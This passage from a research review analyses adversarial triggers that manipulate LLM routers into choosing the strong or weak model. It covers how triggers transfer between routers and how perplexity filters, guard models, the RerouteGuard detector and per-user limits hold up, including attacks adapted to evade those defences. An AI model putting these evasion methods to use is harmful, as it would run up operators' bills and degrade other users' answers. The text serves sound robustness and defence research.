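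Shafran and colleagues report results only for random strings of ten tokens. Testing random strings of 20 and 50 tokens would show how much of the improvement requires a search. Length alone is clearly not enough, because the readable hard-question triggers are about five times as long as the ten-token ones and usually less effective.

If a trigger's effect depends on its share of the text, it should work less well on long queries. Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern for harmful requests that the attacker wants the weak model to answer. Their success rates were 97% to 100% for plainly worded requests but 0% to 78% for requests wrapped in nested fictional scenes. They suggest that long templates weaken the trigger.

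The figures do not show this, because they appear to be the weak model's share of all queries rather than downgrade rates. For each router, the average over the five kinds of request is within a tenth of a point of the weak-model share reported elsewhere in the study. Short, plain requests may have gone to the weak model even without a trigger.

### Inside the fine-tuned LLM

Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause in how the fine-tuned LLM represents queries internally. They selected 1,129 "simple" queries with scores consistently below the threshold and 1,156 "complex" ones with scores consistently above it, then made a copy of each with a trigger in front. They recorded the last hidden layer for every original and copy, which is the list of numbers from which the router computes its output. They then used principal component analysis to reduce each list to two numbers, its positions along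 the two directions in which the queries varied most.

On the resulting plot, the queries with triggers form a compact cluster, well apart from the simple queries and closer to the complex ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack works because the router treats queries with triggers as about as complex as hard questions.

The closeness of triggered queries to complex ones is partly guaranteed, because the router computes its score from this layer, and a trigger that raises the score has to move the layer's values towards those that produce high scores. The compactness of the triggered group is more informative. Simple and complex queries end up together once they carry a trigger, which suggests that the trigger largely overrides the question. That would explain why one trigger can work on very different questions.

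The analysis covers a single router, so it would not explain transfer. If triggers worked by imitating hard questions, they should also work on other routers that classify the same questions as hard, and triggers distilled from real hard questions should transfer especially well. But on the fine-tuned LLM itself, these distilled triggers did no better than random tokens on GSM8K. Comparing how two routers represent the same triggered queries would be a more direct test.

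### The direction of the push

If odd text generally raises the score, that would help every transferred trigger aimed at the strong model. Even if the target router lacks the peculiarity that the search exploited, the trigger would still raise the score by adding odd text. The low downgrade rate after transfer, 1.2% on average, fits this explanation, as do the garbled triggers that were meant to lower the fine-tuned LLM's score but raised it.

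Whether added text raises or lowers a router's score depends on both the router and the text. Garbled text tends to raise the score on some routers, including the fine-tuned LLM, but on MMLU and GSM8K the plain instructions downgraded more of that router's queries than they upgraded. Either kind of text readily lowers the matrix factorization router's score, provided that the attacker chose the garbled tokens for that purpose.

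If this account is right, triggers aimed at the weak model should transfer worse than those aimed at the strong one, because routers' general reaction to odd text would work against them. Neither Shafran and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report testing a weak-model trigger on a router other than the one used to build it.

### General theories of transfer

Research on other classifiers offers a way to organize these causes. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), Demontis, Melis and colleagues analysed attacks on classifiers of images and Android malware. Suppose that an attacker moves an input a small distance ε in the direction that most increases the surrogate's error. To a first approximation, the target's error changes by

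ε |g| cos θ,

where g is the gradient of the target's error with respect to the input and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The size |g| measures how sensitive the target is to any small change. The cosine measures how well the surrogate's best direction agrees with the target's. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's error surface. A complex surrogate has more accidental peaks, and an attack that climbs one of them may find nothing similar on the target.

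The formula is only an analogy for routers, because replacing ten tokens is not a small change. Sensitivity roughly corresponds to the effect of random tokens, which is a good predictor of transfer. Across the twelve combinations of target and benchmark, the upgrade rates for random tokens and transferred triggers have a correlation of about 0.8. Gradient agreement corresponds to similarity in how two routers represent text, and the OpenAI-embedding pair supports the prediction that attacks transfer better when this similarity is high.

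Agreement between the two routers, measured by cosine, is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why triggers transfer better from matrix factorization to the BERT classifier than in reverse. The difference remains after subtracting the effect of random tokens, so the surrogate's complexity is a possible explanation. Matrix factorization adds only a simple scoring rule to its embedding, whereas the BERT classifier is a fully retrained deep network. This fits the theory, which predicts that triggers transfer better from simpler surrogates.

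Other comparisons fit the complexity explanation less well. The fine-tuned LLM is far larger than the BERT classifier, but it was a better surrogate against matrix factorization in both studies. Complexity is also hard to define here, since the two apparently simple routers rely on a large embedding model. Demontis and colleagues also found that complex targets tend to be more vulnerable, yet the fine-tuned LLM had the lowest average upgrade rate after transfer.

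Research on attacks against language models themselves suggests that transfer between routers will be uneven. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested triggers meant to make chatbots comply with harmful requests and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models. Routers look more uniformly vulnerable, but this comparison overstates how well attacks transfer to them, because even a random string often changes a router's choice between two models, whereas it rarely makes a chatbot comply with a harmful request.

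In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He report two predictors of transfer between language models: how similarly the models represent ordinary prompts, and how strongly the attack works on the model where it was built. When they made models more similar by training one on another's harmless answers, transfer increased. The router results also support the link between similarity and transfer, since Tang and colleagues found that their attack improved as the surrogate agreed with the target on more ordinary questions.

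An attack's strength on its surrogate router poorly predicts how well it transfers to other routers. Triggers built on the BERT classifier made that router send every query meant for the weak model to the strong one, but they were the least effective triggers against the matrix factorization router. Triggers built for a single query were even stronger on their surrogates but gained little on other routers.

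Angell and colleagues also found that attacks in natural language, such as asking a model to play a character, transferred more often than attacks written in ciphers. Among router attacks, however, garbled triggers have usually done better than readable ones. A router attack only has to change the number the router produces, so it can work without the intelligible request that a chatbot needs in order to comply.

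## What filters, secrecy and limits achieve against each attacker

Operators can withhold information from attackers, screen queries before they reach the router, or limit what each account can do. Whether a defence hinders an attacker depends mostly on what the attack needs from the target router.

| Defence | Attacker with scores or gradients | Attacker who trains on decisions | Zero-shot attacker |
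|---|---|---|---|
| Secret parameters and scores | Has to use a surrogate | No effect | No effect |
| Hiding which model answered | No effect | Has to infer the decisions | No effect |
| Limit on queries per account | No effect on building the trigger | Gets fewer decisions per account | No effect on building the trigger |
| Perplexity filter | Can adapt, at a price | Not tested | Stops most garbled triggers but not readable ones |
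| Detector trained on triggers | Can partly adapt | Not tested | Stops the kinds it was trained on |
| Separate threshold for each user | Limits the cost per account | Limits the cost per account | Limits the cost per account |

### Secret parameters and hidden decisions

On the RouteLLM routers, the average upgrade rate fell from 94% to 70% when the attacker had to use a surrogate. Keeping parameters and scores secret gives an operator roughly that much protection and costs nothing. An operator who deploys a published router unchanged does not get this protection, because the attacker can download the same router.

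Hiding the chosen model is harder for a company that sells routing. Tang and colleagues surveyed OpenRouter, Switchpoint, NotDiamond and Microsoft's Azure model router, and report that these services list the models they choose among and name the chosen one in the data returned with each answer. They attribute this to billing, since the price depends on the model and customers need to know which one was chosen to check their bill.

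That reason applies to the routing service's direct customer, often a company that builds an application on top of it. The application's users may pay a flat price and have no bill to check, so the company can hide the router's choice of model from them. Hiding it helps less if the attacker can open an account with the same routing service and study its decisions there.

Attackers can also infer hidden routing decisions from the answers, as Tang and colleagues' word-frequency classifier for ChatGPT suggests. Shafran and colleagues expect that response times could also reveal which model answered.

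An attacker who has to guess the router's decisions needs to ask more questions. On a two-model router that splits its traffic evenly, a visible decision gives one bit of information, and a guess that is right 80% of the time gives about 0.28 bits. Getting as much information as 120 visible decisions provide would take roughly 430 questions. At the 0.8 cents per question that Tang and colleagues paid, those questions would cost about $3.50 instead of $0.98, which would not deter many attackers.

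Limiting the number of queries has a similar weakness. A strict limit could help, since the attack on the BERT classifier was much weaker with 80 decisions than with 120. But an honest user may easily send 120 queries, and an attacker can spread them over several accounts or use a zero-shot trigger instead. Tang and colleagues recommend rate limits and monitoring but tested neither.

### Filtering by perplexity

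Garbled triggers look unnatural, so a filter can try to recognize them by their perplexity, which measures how hard they are for a language model to predict. Shafran and colleagues computed it with GPT-2, which is small enough that checking every query takes little compute. The operator measures the perplexity of ordinary queries, sets a threshold, and either rejects queries above it or sends them to the weak model.

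In one example, which used a trigger for similarity-weighted ranking on GSM8K, a threshold of 55 flagged 97% of the queries with the trigger and 3% of those without it. The paper reports similar results for other triggers and benchmarks.

Even a false-alarm rate of 3% matters when attacks are rare. If one query in a hundred carries a trigger, about three quarters of the flagged queries contain no trigger. Sending flagged queries to the weak model is gentler than rejecting them, but it would help an attacker who wants other people's queries to go there, since the attacker could use any text that sets off the filter.

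Shafran and colleagues then repeated the search with an attacker who accounts for the filter. At the same threshold, the filter flagged none of the queries in the corresponding example. Across ten triggers per router, a random query with a trigger had higher perplexity than a random ordinary query 66% to 71% of the time on GSM8K and 50% to 55% on the other two benchmarks. Chance would give 50%.

However, this lowers the attacker's upgrade rate. The table gives the average rates in percent, first for ordinary triggers and then for triggers designed to account for the filter.

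| Benchmark | Similarity-weighted ranking | Matrix factorization | BERT classifier | Fine-tuned LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 100 → 100 | 100 → 98 | 100 → 98 | 73 → 51 |
| MMLU | 90 → 59 | 78 → 74 | 100 → 66 | 95 → 89 |
| GSM8K | 98 → 70 | 100 → 98 | 100 → 88 | 94 → 81 |

The average falls from 94% to 81%. Shafran and colleagues say the change does not significantly affect the attack. This is true for matrix factorization, but not for the BERT classifier on MMLU, where the rate falls by a third.

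All these rates are for the white-box setting, and Shafran and colleagues report no transfer test of such triggers. The loss could well be larger after transfer, because much of a transferred trigger's effect comes from the target's general reaction to odd text, and making a trigger look natural removes some of that oddness. A white-box attacker can make up for the loss by searching on the target's own scores, but a zero-shot attacker cannot. Shafran and colleagues' conclusion that perplexity filtering is ineffective is therefore well supported only for attackers with access to the target. Testing each router's existing triggers on the other three would show whether it also holds for attackers without that access.

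A perplexity filter has trouble catching readable triggers, even if the attacker knows nothing about the filter. Zhang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 39 for ordinary GSM8K queries, 44 for queries with a hard-question trigger, and 113 for queries with a trigger from the score-based search. No threshold could separate the ordinary queries well from those with the hard-question trigger.

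They also tested a filter with a threshold of about 224, chosen so that typical queries would pass. Judging by their accuracy figures, it caught only about 6% of the GSM8K queries with score-based triggers. It caught more of them on open-ended questions from real users, but by the same figures it also flagged about 14% of the ordinary questions. The earlier study's threshold of 55 would likely flag some ordinary questions in mixed traffic too, because ordinary MT-Bench questions average 49.

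### Other general-purpose defences

Zhang and colleagues also tried two of Meta's safety filters, which were not designed for this purpose. Prompt Guard flagged most queries with triggers but also nearly all the ordinary ones, while Llama Guard did about as well as guessing. A majority vote among the four RouteLLM routers did not help. The score-based search succeeded on 99% of queries against the vote, compared with 92% against matrix factorization alone. A vote among routers trained on different data might do better, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

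A language model could also judge whether each query looks natural, or paraphrase it to remove odd text. Shafran and colleagues consider both impractical because of the extra model call, and warn that paraphrasing could make the answers worse. The router could avoid the second problem by scoring the paraphrase but sending the original query to the chosen model.

The percentage the extra call adds to the bill depends on how queries are split between the models. At the prices implied by the 2024 OpenRouter test, calling Llama once more for every query would have raised the bill by about 70%, because almost every query already went to Llama. With an even split between Llama and GPT-4o, the increase would be about 16%.

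Tang and colleagues tested a defence, adapted from work on chatbot jailbreaks, that inserts spaces into the trigger to break up its tokens. They report that it reduced their attack's success only slightly. The table adds the rates without a trigger, which their comparison omits. All figures are strong-model rates in percent.

| Router and questions | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger with added spaces |
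|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier, MT-Bench-101 | 60 | 93 | 95 |
| BERT classifier, Arena-Hard | 55 | 84 | 81 |
| GraphRouter, MT-Bench-101 | 46 | 73 | 71 |
| GraphRouter, Arena-Hard | 67 | 83 | 73 |
| RouterDC, MT-Bench-101 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RouterDC, Arena-Hard | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The RouterDC results barely test the defence, because nearly all the questions went to a strong model anyway. On GraphRouter with Arena-Hard, the spaces removed 10 of the 16 points the trigger had added, more than a slight loss. The test also puts spaces only in the trigger. An operator does not know where the trigger is and would have to alter the whole query, which could affect the routing of queries without a trigger.

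### A detector trained on triggers

Zhang and colleagues built RerouteGuard, a detector that compares queries in pairs. A small language model, XLM-RoBERTa, encodes both queries, and a classifier predicts whether they are of the same kind (both ordinary or both with a trigger). RerouteGuard pairs each new query with four ordinary ones and blocks it if the classifier labels at least three of the pairs as different. Each check takes about 9 milliseconds, compared with 40 for the BERT classifier and 8 seconds for similarity-weighted ranking.

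The comparison seems essential, because when Zhang and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on single queries, it worked on open-ended questions but flagged more than 85% of the ordinary queries in MMLU and GSM8K.

RerouteGuard detected each of the three attacks with at least 99% accuracy on all four sets of questions. Zhang and colleagues put the average false-alarm rate below 2.5% in their introduction and below 4% in their conclusion. The detector was right on 96% of 11,421 legitimate questions that all four routers scored as hard, so it would block about one in 25 of the questions that most need the strong model.

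Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on new triggers, but generated them with the same three methods as the training triggers. They generated 50 triggers with each method, trained on 30 and kept ten for the test. They did not include the low-perplexity triggers that Shafran and colleagues had described a year earlier, and Tang and colleagues' triggers did not exist yet. Training the detector on two of the methods and testing it on the third would give some idea of how well it detects an unfamiliar attack.

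The table gives the success rates, in percent, measured for attackers who know about the detector and use its output while building the trigger.

| Target | Score-based, no detector | Score-based, with detector | Gradient, no detector | Gradient, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 100 | 0 | 99 | 32 |
| Matrix factorization | 98 | 0 | 86 | 26 |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 98 | 0 | 93 | 27 |
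| Fine-tuned LLM | 80 | 0 | 98 | 31 |

The gradient attack found triggers that get past the detector, so the 0% for the score-based search shows only that this search failed. The gradient triggers used on matrix factorization and similarity-weighted ranking must have come from another router, so triggers can get past the detector and still transfer.

The gradient attack kept roughly 30% of its success on every router. Zhang and colleagues do not give results for individual triggers, so this could mean that each trigger got past the detector on about a third of the queries, or that three of the ten triggers nearly always got past it and the others never did. The second case would be much worse for the operator, because an attacker who could see the decisions would soon find a trigger that works.

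### Limits for each user

An operator can also watch for users whose queries go to the strong model unusually often and raise their threshold. Shafran and colleagues suggest thresholds that adjust automatically to keep each user's strong-model rate steady. They did not test the idea, but it does not depend on how the attacker built the trigger.

Suppose the operator sets each user's threshold at the median of that user's recent scores. If the user adds a trigger to every query, all the scores rise, the threshold rises with them, and half the queries still go to the weak model. The user could instead add the trigger only to the most important queries, so the limit controls the bill but not which queries get the strong model.

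The method needs several queries from a user before it can act. If each honest query had an independent 50% chance of going to the strong model, about one honest user in a thousand would get ten strong-model answers in a row, so ten queries would be enough to raise suspicion. But real users vary much more than that. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* found that a BERT-based router sent all coding and mathematics queries to the most powerful model, even when simpler models would have been enough. With that router, the method could not tell an honest programmer from an attacker.

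Shafran and colleagues point out the main weakness: an attacker can open many accounts, even one for each query. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the attacker's aim. At 2024 prices, a question to GPT-4o through OpenRouter cost about 0.35 cents, so ten free answers are worth at most 3.5 cents. Any real cost of opening an account would make arbitrage pointless, but it might not stop someone who only wants to run up the operator's bill.

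Per-user limits can also hurt people whose queries an attacker intercepts and adds a trigger to. The trigger raises these users' thresholds, so once it is gone, their hard questions may go to the weak model until the thresholds fall.

### What a robustness test should state

Upgrade rates from different studies are comparable only if the reader knows how each test was set up. A fair test of a router, with or without a defence, should state:

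- What the attacker could get from the target (gradients, scores, decisions or nothing), and the same for any filter or detector in front of it.
- How many queries the attacker sent to the target before the measured attack, including any used to choose the best of several triggers.
- How closely the surrogate is related to the target, in particular whether they share training data or an embedding model, and whether the target was itself one of the surrogates.
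- What random text of the same length (or, for a readable trigger, an unrelated readable passage) does in the same position.
- The upgrade and downgrade rates, the strong-model rate without a trigger, and the number of queries behind each. Without the starting rate, RouterDC's 100% in the whitespace test looks like an attack that survived a defence.
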